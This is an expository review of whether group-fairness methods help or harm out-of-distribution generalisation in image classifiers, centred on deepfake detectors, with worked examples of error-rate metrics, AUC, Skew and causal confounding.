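# Does making an image classifier fairer cause it to generalise better? Fairness, out-of-distribution accuracy and their confounders

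## Background on group fairness, generalisation and causal graphs

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes, such as healthy and diseased, or real and fake. It has group fairness if it works about equally well for people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, race, skin tone or age. It generalises if it keeps working on images from a different source than the ones it learned from. Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier fairer helps or harms its generalisation. The disagreement is most explicit over deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is genuine or was made or altered by software.

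Until 2025 most work on these detectors treated fairness as something that reduced detection performance. *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (Ju, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first training methods designed to make detectors fairer. It described a trade-off between fairness and detection performance as usual, and its tuning rule allowed a loss of up to 5% in detection performance. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (Ding, Yi and colleagues, 2025) criticised later fairness methods for often still reducing accuracy. *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argued instead that making a detector fairer causes it to generalise better, and that two other factors had hidden the effect. Cheng and colleagues made a weaker claim in their conference slides, where they wrote that fairness can help "in some cases". The stronger claim has spread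 more widely. For example, *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) credits Cheng and colleagues with having established causal links between fairness and generalisation.

Studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Ju and colleagues found that detection improved, but they tested on held-out images from the same datasets they trained on, which is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar data. On unfamiliar data, results conflict even for a single method. In *Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) introduced a fairness method that later papers call PG-FDD. They compared it with Xception, a standard network trained without any fairness method, using a dataset that neither had seen. AUC, a measure of detection on which 50% is chance, rose from 62.7% to 74.4%. Lu, Li and colleagues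 (2026) reran the comparison on the same dataset in *FairReL* and found a rise from 70.9% to 75.4%. Cheng and colleagues also reran it, but found a fall from 70.9% to 68.3%. All three teams found PG-FDD fairer than Xception, but they disagreed on whether it also generalised better.

### Scores, error rates and group gaps

A detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the image is more likely fake. Researchers must choose a threshold above which an image counts as fake. Ju and colleagues used 0.5. Lu and colleagues chose the threshold at which each detector caught 90% of the fakes in a held-out part of its training dataset, then kept that threshold for every other dataset.

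Once there is a threshold, there are two error rates to watch:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes that the detector flags. If it flags 90 of 100 fakes, the TPR is 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real images that it wrongly flags. If it flags 5 of 100 real images, the FPR is 5%.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image. For example, if three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real images score 0.5 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in five of the six fake–real pairs, so the AUC is about 83%.

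A classifier can therefore have a high AUC and still make useless decisions. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run that ended with an AUC of 93.9% and an FPR of 100%. The detector still ranked most fakes above most real images, but every score had drifted above the threshold, so it classified every image as fake.

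A group gap is the difference in any of these measures between demographic groups. The best detector in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (Trinh and Liu, 2021) had nearly the same error rate on men (9.8%) and women (9.9%). But its FPR was 7.7% for men and 14.0% for women, a gap of 6.3 percentage points, so a genuine photograph of a woman was almost twice as likely to be called a fake as one of a man.

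Differences between more than two groups can be reduced to one number in several ways. Brown and Russell take the largest difference between any two groups. Ju and colleagues also add up each group's distance from the overall rate. For four groups of equal size with FPRs of 5%, 5%, 15% and 15%, the first method gives 10 percentage points and the second gives 20. Cheng and colleagues use Skew, which is zero when treatment is equal and larger when treatment is less fair. Gaps from different papers are comparable only if the measure, the groups and the threshold all match.

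A detector can also look fair on one measure and unfair on another. When Lu and colleagues tested plain Xception on one unseen dataset, its AUC within each group ranged only from 59.3% for Black women to 61.6% for white women. At their fixed threshold, though, the largest difference between groups in TPR or FPR was 37 points. The detector separated fake from real images about equally badly in every group, but it gave higher scores to both real and fake images of some groups, so error rates at a single threshold differed widely.

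A gap of zero is also not good in itself. Ezeakunne and colleagues describe a failed run in which error rates were equal across groups because the model labelled every image as fake.

### Two kinds of shift

"Generalisation" covers at least two changes between training data and test data, and fairness need not bear on them in the same way.

In the first, the demographic mix changes and the task stays the same. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on group A and 80% of the time on group B. Its accuracy is 93.5% on data that is 90% group A, but 87.5% on data split evenly between the groups. Its accuracy on each group hasn't changed, but more of the data comes from the group on which it is less accurate. For the same change in mix, a smaller accuracy gap between the groups necessarily means a smaller drop in overall accuracy.

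In the second case, the content of the task changes. The usual example is a forgery method absent from the training data. Brown and Russell test for this by training on real videos and on fakes from every method in a dataset except Face2Face, then testing on real videos and Face2Face fakes. New cameras, lighting or video compression are also changes of this kind. The resulting loss of accuracy can't be calculated from the gap between groups. If fairness helps here, it must be because the detector has learned something different about fakes, which is the more interesting claim.

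### The deepfake datasets and their demographic labels

The standard test of generalisation mixes the two shifts. Researchers train a detector on FaceForensics++ (FF++), a collection of YouTube videos with fakes made by five methods. They then test it on three other collections: Celeb-DF, which holds face-swapped videos of celebrities; DFD, a Google dataset that uses paid actors; and DFDC, from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, with varied actors, scenes and forgery methods. The cross-dataset AUC is the AUC on a dataset not used in training, and it is usually much lower than the AUC on FF++. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, plain Xception scored 97.9% on FF++, 80.7% on DFD, 70.9% on Celeb-DF and 60.6% on DFDC.

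To measure fairness, these studies commonly sort the faces into six groups, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The counts below come from Lu and colleagues, who left out faces labelled as any other race.

| Dataset | Asian men | White men | Black men | Asian women | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ | 2,475 | 31,281 | 1,468 | 8,013 | 31,281 | 1,111 |
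| Celeb-DF | none | 81,194 | 600 | none | 5,389 | 30 |
| DFD | none | 7,784 | 6,482 | none | 4,127 | 1,639 |
| DFDC | 2,144 | 21,755 | 9,603 | 1,915 | 18,502 | 9,306 |

Black faces make up about 3% of FF++, under 1% of Celeb-DF, 41% of DFD and 30% of DFDC. When a detector trained on FF++ is tested on DFD, both the forgeries and the population change, and the overall AUC cannot separate their effects. Two of the three test sets have only four of the six groups. Celeb-DF has only 30 images of Black women, so one extra mistake changes an error rate for that group by more than three percentage points. Any fairness score that weights all groups equally will be noisy on that dataset.

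The labels are a second source of noise, because the datasets did not come with them. *GBDF* (Nadimpalli and Rattani, 2022) added gender labels by hand. Ju and colleagues took gender and race labels from a separate annotation project and rechecked them, and Cheng and colleagues followed the same protocol. *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) used software to label a newer and larger collection. One program matched the main colour of each face's skin to a ten-step scale, and others predicted gender and age.

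To check the result, they had three people label a sample of images and took the majority view as the truth. Part of the sample was images on which the new labels disagreed with older ones. On the FF++ images in that part, the new gender labels were right 79 percentage points more often than the older ones. This shows that some of the older labels were wrong, but it doesn't give their overall error rate, because the team picked those images for the disagreement. Random labelling mistakes put people in the wrong group, which tends to make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Mistakes related to lighting or skin tone could make it look larger or smaller.

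Some recent results on the same four datasets do not test generalisation in this sense. Ezeakunne and colleagues trained on AI-Face, which includes images from all four datasets, and they say that their test measures performance on held-out parts of the same collection. They report an AUC of 95.6% on DFDC, where the best detector in Cheng and colleagues' comparison reached 66.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from the easier test.

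### Causal graphs

If fairer detectors had higher cross-dataset AUC, that association could have several explanations. A causal graph is a diagram that keeps these explanations distinct. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another represents an assumption that the first variable affects the second. The arrows never form a loop, so the diagram is called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Researchers choose the arrows using their knowledge of the subject, and the same data can often fit more than one graph.

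A third variable can stand in three different relations to a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and the right treatment differs for each.

A **confounder** is a variable that affects two others. For example, grey hair and heart disease both become more common with age, so they are correlated although neither causes the other. Comparing people of the same age removes this correlation.

A **mediator** lies on the path between a cause and its effect. For example, regular exercise prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only people with equal blood pressure misses that part of the effect, so estimating the whole effect means not adjusting for the mediator.

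A **collider** is a common effect of two variables. Selecting cases by that effect can make the variables seem related when they aren't. For example, a restaurant can survive on good food or a good location. The two may be unrelated across all restaurants but seem to trade off among those still open, because the ones in bad locations mostly needed good food to survive. Something similar could happen with published detectors. If a method gets published by being either unusually fair or unusually good on new data, published detectors will show a trade-off that need not exist among all the detectors people have trained.

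Controlling for every variable is therefore a bad idea, because while controlling for a confounder removes a bias, controlling for a collider introduces one. Cheng and colleagues draw a graph in which fairness affects generalisation, and the mix of sensitive attributes in the data and the model's capacity (how complex a function it can learn) are both confounders. Their conclusion depends on those two variables actually being confounders and on there being no other important ones.

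The last piece of notation distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. A low barometer reading is good evidence of rain because air pressure affects both. Pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, because it does not change the air pressure. If X is the reading and Y is rain, then P(Y | X = low) is the probability of rain given that the reading happens to be low, and P(Y | do(X = low)) is the probability of rain if someone forces the reading low. Here do(X) means setting X from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. For the barometer, the first probability is high and the second is the ordinary chance of rain.

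A table of published detectors provides only observational data. Each detector's architecture, training data and training method determine its fairness and also affect how well it generalises. Testing the causal claim requires do(fairness), which means making the same detector fairer while changing nothing else. Researchers cannot set fairness directly. They can only change the training, for instance by giving more weight to faces from rare groups, and then check whether the group gap shrinks. Cheng and colleagues used a change of this kind to stand in for do(fairness), and estimated that it raised AUC by 2.35 percentage points on average. But the change in training may have improved the detector in some way other than by shrinking the group gap.

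The claim that fairness improves generalisation depends on three questions. Do fairer classifiers do better on new data? If so, do they still do better than less fair ones with the same capacity and the same demographic mix in their data? If they do, is fairness the cause, or do some training methods improve both?

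## Why smaller group gaps might help or hurt on new data

The main reason to expect a fairer classifier to generalise better is that an unfair one may be relying on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other data. The argument goes like this:

1. In the training data, a demographic cue predicts the label. For example, most of the fakes may show people from one group.
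2. The classifier learns to use the cue because that lowers its training error. Its error rates then differ between groups.
3. In new data the cue no longer predicts the label, or predicts the opposite, so the classifier makes more mistakes.
4. A fairness method that stops the classifier from using the cue prevents those mistakes.

### The shortcut in numbers

Suppose half of all images are fake, and the real ones come equally from groups A and B. In the training data, 90% of the fakes come from group A, but in the test data only 50% do. One genuine sign of forgery gives the right answer for 80% of images in each group.

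A detector that ignores group and uses only the sign is right 80% of the time on both datasets. A detector that also uses group can do slightly better in training. Only one in six training images from group B is fake, so calling every image from that group real is right about 83% of the time, compared with 80% for following the sign. The detector with the fewest training errors therefore calls every group B image real and uses the sign only in group A.

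| | Uses group | Ignores group |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught in group A | 80% | 80% |
| Fakes caught in group B | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy on training data | 81% | 80% |
| Accuracy on test data | 65% | 80% |

The detector that uses group is one point more accurate in training but 15 points less accurate at test. A fairness method that required equal error rates would rule it out. But the benefit depends on how much the new data differ from the training data. If more than 87.5% of the test fakes came from group A, the detector that uses group would still be more accurate.

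AUC can miss the harm entirely. If both detectors give each image a probability of being fake, both have a test AUC of 80%. An image with the sign of forgery still scores higher than one without it, whichever group it comes from, so the ranking is no worse. The extra mistakes come from group B's scores falling below the threshold. A stronger cue would damage the ranking too: if only 10% of the real training images had come from group A, the test AUC of the detector that uses group would be 65%. (With a graded sign of forgery instead of a yes-or-no one, even the weaker cue would lower AUC somewhat.)

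Some fairness methods also leave the shortcut in place. Cheng and colleagues give more weight to images from rare groups, which does not change the share of fakes within each group. In the example, one in six images from group B would still be fake after weighting, and the detector with the fewest errors would still label every image from that group as real. To remove the shortcut, the weights would also have to equalise the share of fakes across groups. Their full method, DAID, also aligns features across groups, which might remove the shortcut.

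Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, tested the argument on data built to fit it. They resampled US census records so that 94% of men and 6% of women had a high income in the training data, then reversed the percentages in the test data. An ordinary classifier got 31.1% of test cases right. Their method, which searches for subsets of the data where the classifier's predictions stop being reliable, got 78.8% without using any group labels. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but few real datasets would change so drastically.

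They also showed that a classifier does not always rely on the shortcut. On images of coloured digits, ordinary training relied on colour when colour predicted the training label better than shape did, and test accuracy was 13.8%. When shape was the better predictor, ordinary training did well and their method failed.

### Does the argument fit deepfakes?

A deepfake detector can learn a demographic shortcut only if a demographic cue predicts which training images are fake. Brown and Russell suggest that such correlations can arise because training datasets consist mostly of white faces, but a group's rarity alone doesn't create one. If Black faces make up 3% of the real images and 3% of the fakes, knowing that a face is Black doesn't help predict whether the image is fake. Trinh and Liu found that most fakes were swaps between faces of different genders or races, so a detector could learn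 to treat mismatched features as a sign of forgery and then miss swaps between people who look alike.

Some evidence suggests that detectors use demographic cues. Cheng and colleagues made heatmaps of the parts of a face that most affected an ordinary detector's output, which were mainly the lips for men and the upper face for women. They concluded that the detector confuses demographic attributes with signs of forgery. That is plausible, but the heatmaps could also look like this if forgeries leave traces in different places on men's and women's faces.

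Ezeakunne and colleagues think the problem is that detectors use skin texture instead of real signs of forgery. After their fairness training, the heatmaps covered a similar small area around the mouth and nose in all six groups. However, they attribute their better scores to equalising the classifier's loss across groups, not to removing demographic information from its features. The detector may still encode that information but no longer use it.

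The bigger difficulty is that deepfake datasets differ mainly in forgery method. *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?* (2023) reports that detectors learn features specific to the methods in their training data. Such a detector will miss new kinds of fakes even if it ignores demographics completely. Removing demographic cues might also change what a detector learns about forgery, in two ways.

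Training may stop once a network has found enough features to fit the data, so blocking a demographic cue could push the network to find another feature. But that feature may be another shortcut. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that judge whether a person has blond hair. When they trained one to ignore the person's sex, it relied more on hair length. Editing the length of the hair changed its answer for 20.4% of photos, up from 15.3%.

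The other possibility is that demographic cues and method-specific forgery cues share the same low-level features. For example, a forgery method might smooth skin in a way that looks different on different complexions. Removing the demographic cue would then also remove a forgery cue that would not work on other methods. But Lu and colleagues argue that demographic features are mostly coarse and smooth, such as skin tone and face shape, while many forgery cues are local, such as the edge where a new face was blended in. *Fair and Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos* (2025) similarly links bias to coarse image patterns and forgery artefacts to fine detail. If they are right, the overlap is small and removing demographic cues would leave the forgery features mostly unchanged. However, both papers use this point to motivate a method, so it is closer to an assumption than a result.

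Results from methods that separate demographic cues from forgery cues are also inconclusive. *FairForensics* (2026) trains a detector with text descriptions of each face's sex, age, race and authenticity, and reports a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But the authenticity descriptions also teach the detector more about forgery, so the improvement may have nothing to do with demographics. There seems to be no direct test of whether removing demographic cues makes a detector learn forgery features that also work on new forgery methods.

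### How fairness can make things worse

Group membership is sometimes legitimately predictive. Many diseases are more common in older patients, and that will also be true at a new hospital, so a classifier that cannot use age loses real information. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, prove that removing sensitive information a classifier would have used must lower its performance when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

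Fairness methods can also erase features that the task needs. Some train the network to produce similar internal features for images from different groups. Lu and colleagues warn that doing this to the whole set of features can blur useful evidence of forgery along with the demographic cues. Their method aligns group averages only within part of the features, and compares fakes only with fakes and real images only with real images. This separation matters when one group has a larger share of fakes, because forcing the overall group averages to match would then erase some of the difference between real and fake.

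A third danger is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the classifier less accurate for the group it served better. If a classifier is right on 95% of images from group A and 80% of those from group B, raising group B to 95% closes the gap, but so does lowering group A to 80%. Lowering group A's accuracy reduces overall accuracy on any dataset that contains group A.

To detect levelling down, we need each group's performance before and after the change, but papers often report only a gap and an average. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison on DFD, the fairness method DAW-FDD had slightly lower Skew than plain Xception (0.528 against 0.564), but its AUC was also lower (71.4% against 80.7%). Levelling down would produce numbers like these, but we can't be sure without the AUC for each group. A lower average doesn't prove levelling down, because the average can fall while the worst-off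 group gains. For example, on a set of bird photographs, Creager and colleagues' method raised accuracy in the worst-off group from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%.

### When only the mix of groups changes

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, worked out when the gain to one group outweighs the loss to the other. They assumed that only the mix of groups changes, so any given classifier has the same average loss on each group in the new data as in the training data. They compared an ordinary classifier, which minimises average training loss, with a fair one, which does the same but must have equal loss on both groups.

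Taking loss to be the error rate, and assuming the ordinary classifier does worse on the minority, the fair classifier is better on new data when the majority's share of that data is below

(minority error − fair error) / (minority error − majority error),

where the minority and majority errors are those of the ordinary classifier. Say these are 20% and 5%. If the fair classifier has an error of 8% on both groups, it wins whenever the majority makes up less than 80% of the new data. If its error is 12%, the limit is about 53%. If it has simply levelled down to 20%, the limit is zero and it never wins.

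Maity and colleagues also give conditions under which the fair classifier is the best possible one for the new data. For fairness that compares error rates separately within each label, it is enough that the best classifier for the new data is itself fair, that the overall share of each label stays the same, and that only the group mix within each label changes. They allow classifiers to make some random choices, which simplifies the mathematics. The first condition isn't enough by itself. In one of their examples it holds, but enforcing fairness on badly skewed training data still makes performance worse.

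Their experimental results match the theory. One experiment used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The fair classifier was more accurate than the ordinary one on test data with equal numbers from four race-and-gender groups (65.2% against 63.4%), but slightly less accurate on test data with the original mix (66.0% against 66.8%).

In one simulation, one group was equally rare under both labels, so group membership did not predict the label. The fair classifier still did better on balanced data, because ordinary training had given too little weight to the rare group. So fairness can help even when there is no demographic shortcut to remove. For deepfake detection, this explanation applies when the population changes between datasets, but not when the forgery method is new, because a new method changes the error rate within each group.

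### When the link between group and label changes

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers whose output would stay the same if an irrelevant attribute of the input were different. When the attribute is gender or race, this property is called counterfactual fairness. Nobody can observe the same person with a different gender, so the researchers looked for signs of the property in ordinary data. They found that which signs to look for depends on the causal relationships in the data.

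In some tasks the input causes the label. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it. In others the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's rating of a film shapes what they write. Deepfake detection seems to be the second kind, since faking an image leaves traces in it. In such tasks, a counterfactually fair classifier must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group, a criterion called equalised odds. If instead the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute, the classifier must give positive answers at the same rate in every group, which is called demographic parity. Demographic parity would be the wrong target for a deepfake detector whenever one group has more fakes.

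Equalised odds is only a sign, however. A classifier can satisfy it and still depend on the attribute.

Veitch and colleagues then proved that, of all the classifiers with the invariance property, the one with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss on new data. The proof assumes that the overall share of each label and the causal process stay the same, while the non-causal association between label and attribute changes. When the input causes the label, the proof needs further assumptions.

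This result doesn't compare invariant classifiers with those that use the attribute. Ignoring the attribute can hurt performance if it carries information that is useful everywhere. But the invariant classifier also has the best worst-case performance over all the permitted changes if the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the attribute adds nothing beyond an accidental link with the label, and if each value of the attribute occurs with more than one label. A new forgery method is not a permitted change, because it alters how being fake affects the image. The theorem supports the shortcut argument but doesn't cover the kind of shift that matters most for deepfakes.

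Their experiments used text, mostly product reviews. They trained classifiers on data in which a review's sentiment matched an unrelated label 30% of the time, then varied that match rate in the test data. Ordinary classifiers got much worse as the match rate rose. When the label was helpfulness, their accuracy was below chance at a match rate of 80%. Adding the fairness penalty that suited the causal direction between label and text made accuracy more stable on new data but slightly lower on data like the training set. The wrong penalty could make the classifier more sensitive to sentiment, as penalising differences in demographic parity did where the label caused the text.

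Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, reached a stronger conclusion for data with selection bias. They considered cases where group and label both affected which cases entered the training data, for example because poorer patients were less likely to be tested. If the association is purely spurious and the overall share of each label is unchanged, the best counterfactually fair classifier on the biased data is also the best classifier of any kind on unbiased data. The same holds if group and the other input features affected selection.

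They tested this on census records with a simulated group attribute. When selection depended on the label, the counterfactually fair classifier was 86.6% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. On the biased data, the fair classifier was less accurate, at 86.1% against 87.7%. When selection depended on the other features, the two were almost equally accurate on unbiased data. The fair classifier's gain on unbiased data was therefore at most one percentage point, even though the data were designed to satisfy the assumptions.

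### Fairness and generalisation methods with the same mathematics

Researchers in fairness and in generalisation have often arrived at the same methods, and Creager and colleagues listed several pairs. A generalisation method divides the training data into environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, and keeps some statistic constant across them. Replacing the environments with demographic groups often produces a known fairness method. Making predictions match across environments among examples with the same label corresponds to equalised odds. Invariant risk minimisation trains a model to use features that have the same relationship to the label in every environment. For a deepfake detector, this roughly corresponds to requiring that a score of 0.7 mean the same chance of being fake in every group. Ezeakunne and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to train their detector.

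The shared mathematics makes a positive effect more plausible, but a model can only learn to ignore the kinds of variation its training environments contain. Training a detector to behave consistently across gender and race does not directly train it to behave consistently across forgery methods. Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, prove that one procedure can deliver both fairness and generalisation, but their proof also requires a diversity condition, and their algorithms are for linear models. Creager and colleagues also cite a large comparison on image tasks in which no invariant method consistently beat ordinary training on new data.

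### Fair in one sense but not in another

Jung and colleagues found that a classifier's group gap can grow even as it relies less on a demographic cue, whereas the shortcut argument assumes that the two go together. They edited face photos from the CelebA and LFW datasets to change the person's apparent sex and as little else as possible. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the edit changed an ordinary classifier's answer for 10.3% of photos. Training to give both versions of a photo the same answer reduced this to 2.5%, but the largest difference in error rates between men and women rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

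They attribute this to the classifier's increased reliance on hair length. Hair length correlates with sex but isn't caused by beards or jawlines, so a classifier can ignore those direct signs of sex and still treat men and women differently. They proved that a counterfactually fair classifier's sensitivity to correlated features like this sets an upper limit on its group gap. Reducing that sensitivity with a further training method brought the gap down to 13.2 points, although accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

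In a smile-recognition task on LFW, one group-fairness method cut the gap between groups from 7.7 to 2.2 points, but changing the person's apparent sex still changed the classifier's answer for 16.1% of photos, down from 18.1%. A smaller group gap is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has stopped using a demographic cue. Jung and colleagues measured accuracy on test photos from the same collections as the training photos, so they did not test out-of-distribution generalisation.

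*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) makes the more ambitious claim that unfairness, shortcuts and some distribution shifts are versions of the same problem. Mehta defines bias as how much information a classifier's predictions carry about an attribute once the true label is known. This is zero exactly when the classifier satisfies equalised odds. By the main theorem, a classifier with similar bias in two problems will also have similar accuracy in the worst-off group, provided that the inputs overlap enough and the loss is smooth. A formula converts the strength of a shortcut into an equivalent imbalance between groups. For example, with equal numbers of each label, a shortcut feature present in 90% of one class and 10% of the other is equivalent to an imbalance of nine to one.

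Mehta tested this on six pairs of problems from image, text and census datasets. In every pair, the predicted difference in worst-group accuracy was within half a percentage point of the observed one. These figures are hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. Mehta reports an observed difference of 5.1% for CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments, but lists their worst-group accuracies under ordinary training as 47.2% and 57.3%, a difference of ten points.

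A classifier that labels every image as real has zero bias and a gap of zero, so neither guarantees accuracy. The theorem is about the worst-off group in each problem, so it does not predict whether making a classifier fairer will improve its overall accuracy on new data.

### Predicted effects under different conditions

| Condition | Predicted effect of the fairness method on new data | Support |
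|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses a demographic cue that fails on new data, and the method removes it | Better | Experiments by Creager and colleagues; proofs by Veitch and colleagues and Anthis and Veitch for certain shifts |
| The cue still predicts the label in new data | Worse | The worked example |
| Only the group mix changes | Better if the majority's share is below a threshold, worse above it | Proof and experiments by Maity and colleagues |
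| The method closes the gap by levelling down | Worse | Arithmetic |
| The method erases forgery evidence along with demographic cues | Worse | Argument by Lu and colleagues |
| The classifier replaces the demographic cue with another shortcut | Little or no gain, possibly worse | Hair-length results from Jung and colleagues, without a test on new data |
| The forgery method changes, and the detector's forgery features stay the same | Little or no change | Follows from the shortcut argument |
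| The forgery method changes, and removing demographic cues leads the detector to more general forgery features | Better | No direct test |

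## How the two quantities are measured and how they correlate

The simplest way to test these predictions is to check whether fairer detectors have a higher AUC on unfamiliar data. Across the 13 existing detectors that Cheng and colleagues compared, there is no reliable relationship in either direction, and the answer depends on how one measures fairness. A change in scores that makes a detector fairer can also raise or lower its AUC by arithmetic alone, without making it any better at spotting fakes.

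### Skew

Skew began as a measure for search results. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, proposed it for the tool that recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. For any one group and the top k results, it is

Skew = ln(group's share of the top k results / group's desired share).

Suppose 40% of qualified candidates are men, but only 20 of the top 100 results are. Skew is ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69 for men and ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 for women. (Geyik and colleagues give the first figure as −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) Zero means a group has exactly its desired share, and a negative value means it has less. Because of the logarithm, half and twice the desired share are equally far from zero. Each group has its own Skew, so Geyik and colleagues summarise a list by the lowest and highest Skew among the groups.

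This formula doesn't involve errors, so using it on a detector requires some choices. We can rank images by score and treat the highest-scoring ones as the search results, but we must still choose each group's desired share. Suppose group B supplies 40% of all images but 60% of the fakes. A perfect detector's list of fakes would be 60% group B. Its Skew for B would be ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 if we set the desired share to B's share of all images, so it would look unfair even though it made no errors. The Skew would be zero if we used B's share of the fakes instead.

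Cheng and colleagues cite Geyik and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Wang and Deng on bias in face recognition. They describe Skew as a measure of how much performance differs between groups, and put the formula in a supplement. They use its absolute value to sort detectors into more and less fair, which doesn't show which group is worse off. If Skew is the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' error rates, plain Xception's Skew of 2.221 on DFDC would mean that one rate was about nine times the other, and its 0.597 on Celeb-DF about 1.8 times. Other formulas would also fit the description, so it is safer to use Skew only to rank detectors on the same dataset.

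### Gaps in error rates

Most other papers on deepfake detectors measure fairness by comparing error rates. A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a detector's scores for real and fake images in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, real images score 0 on average and fakes score 2. In group B, the averages are 1 and 3. The groups are the same size, and half the images in each are fake.

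If the detector labels everything that scores above 1 as fake, the FPR is 15.9% in group A and 50.0% in group B. The TPR is 84.1% in group A and 97.7% in group B. The table gives the values of six common measures in this case. The subscript g stands for a group, and "range" means the highest group's value minus the lowest group's.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example (points) |
|---|---|---|
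| Demographic parity gap | Range of the share of images labelled fake | 23.9 |
| Summed FPR gap | Σ ∣FPR_g − overall FPR∣ | 34.1 |
| Maximum equalised-odds gap | Range of FPR or range of TPR, whichever is larger | 34.1 |
| Summed equalised-odds gap | Σ (∣FPR_g − average FPR∣ + ∣TPR_g − average TPR∣) | 47.7 |
| Accuracy gap | Range of accuracy | 10.3 |
| AUC gap | Range of AUC within each group | 0 |

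The metric names are not fully standardised. Lu and colleagues and Ezeakunne and colleagues use FMEO for the maximum equalised-odds gap, but *FairForensics* describes FMEO as a mean.

The fairness ranking of real detectors can also depend on the measure used. Ezeakunne and colleagues compared eleven detectors across six groups defined by gender and skin tone. EfficientNet-B4, a standard network, had the smallest demographic parity gap (8.6 points), but its maximum equalised-odds gap was the third largest (17.6 points).

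The summed measures tend to grow with the number of groups, so a sum over the four groups in Celeb-DF is not comparable with a sum over the six in DFDC. Small groups are also a problem. Lu and colleagues trained their own detector three times and found that its fairness scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points. This shows that training was stable, but not how much the scores would change with a different sample, because all three runs used the same test images, including Celeb-DF's 30 of Black women.

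The threshold matters as well. Raising it from 1 to 3 in the example lowers the FPR to 0.1% in group A and 2.3% in group B:

- The difference in FPR falls from 34.1 points to 2.1, so the detector looks much fairer.
- The logarithm of the ratio between the two FPRs rises from 1.15 to 2.82, so the detector looks much less fair.
- The maximum equalised-odds gap stays at 34.1 points, because the detector now catches 15.9% of fakes in group A and 50.0% in group B.

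Lu and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance partly to stop detectors from looking fair in this way. They also checked that their detector, FairReL, had not reduced its FPR gap by flagging fewer fakes. On DFDC it caught 62.5% of fakes, compared with 60.5% for Effort, the detector they built it on.

### How closing a gap can change AUC

In the example, the detector separates real from fake images equally well in both groups. Within each group, a random fake's score minus a random real image's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 92.1%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

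The AUC for the whole dataset, or pooled AUC, also compares fakes from one group with real images from the other. If d is the distance between the real and fake averages within a group and s is the shift between groups, then

pooled AUC = ½Φ(d/√2) + ¼Φ((d + s)/√2) + ¼Φ((d − s)/√2).

The first term covers pairs from the same group, which make up half of all pairs. The second covers fakes from group B paired with real images from group A, where the shift makes the fake easier to pick out. The third covers fakes from group A paired with real images from group B, where the shift makes it harder. With d = 2 and s = 1, these three probabilities are 92.1%, 98.3% and 76.0%, and the pooled AUC is 89.7%. The pooled AUC is lower than the same-group probability because the shift lowers the third probability more than it raises the second.

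Subtracting 1 from every score in group B would close all the gaps and raise the pooled AUC by 2.5 points, to 92.1%. The fairer detector would be no better at telling real from fake within either group, though a researcher might conclude from the higher AUC that it had learned better signs of forgery. Keeping the original scores and using a threshold of 2 for group B would give the same decisions as the subtraction but leave the pooled AUC at 89.7%.

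The effect can also go the other way. The formula assumes that group B supplies half of the fakes and half of the real images. If it supplies more of the fakes, its higher scores help the pooled AUC:

| Group B's share of fakes | Group B's share of real images | Pooled AUC with the shift | Pooled AUC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 95.4% | 92.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 82.1% | 92.1% |

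Removing the same shift can raise pooled AUC by ten points or lower it by more than three, depending on the test data. Removing it has almost no effect when group B is small. If B made up 3% of both the real and the fake images, about the share of Black faces in FF++, the shift would lower pooled AUC by only 0.3 points, although half of B's real images would still be labelled fake.

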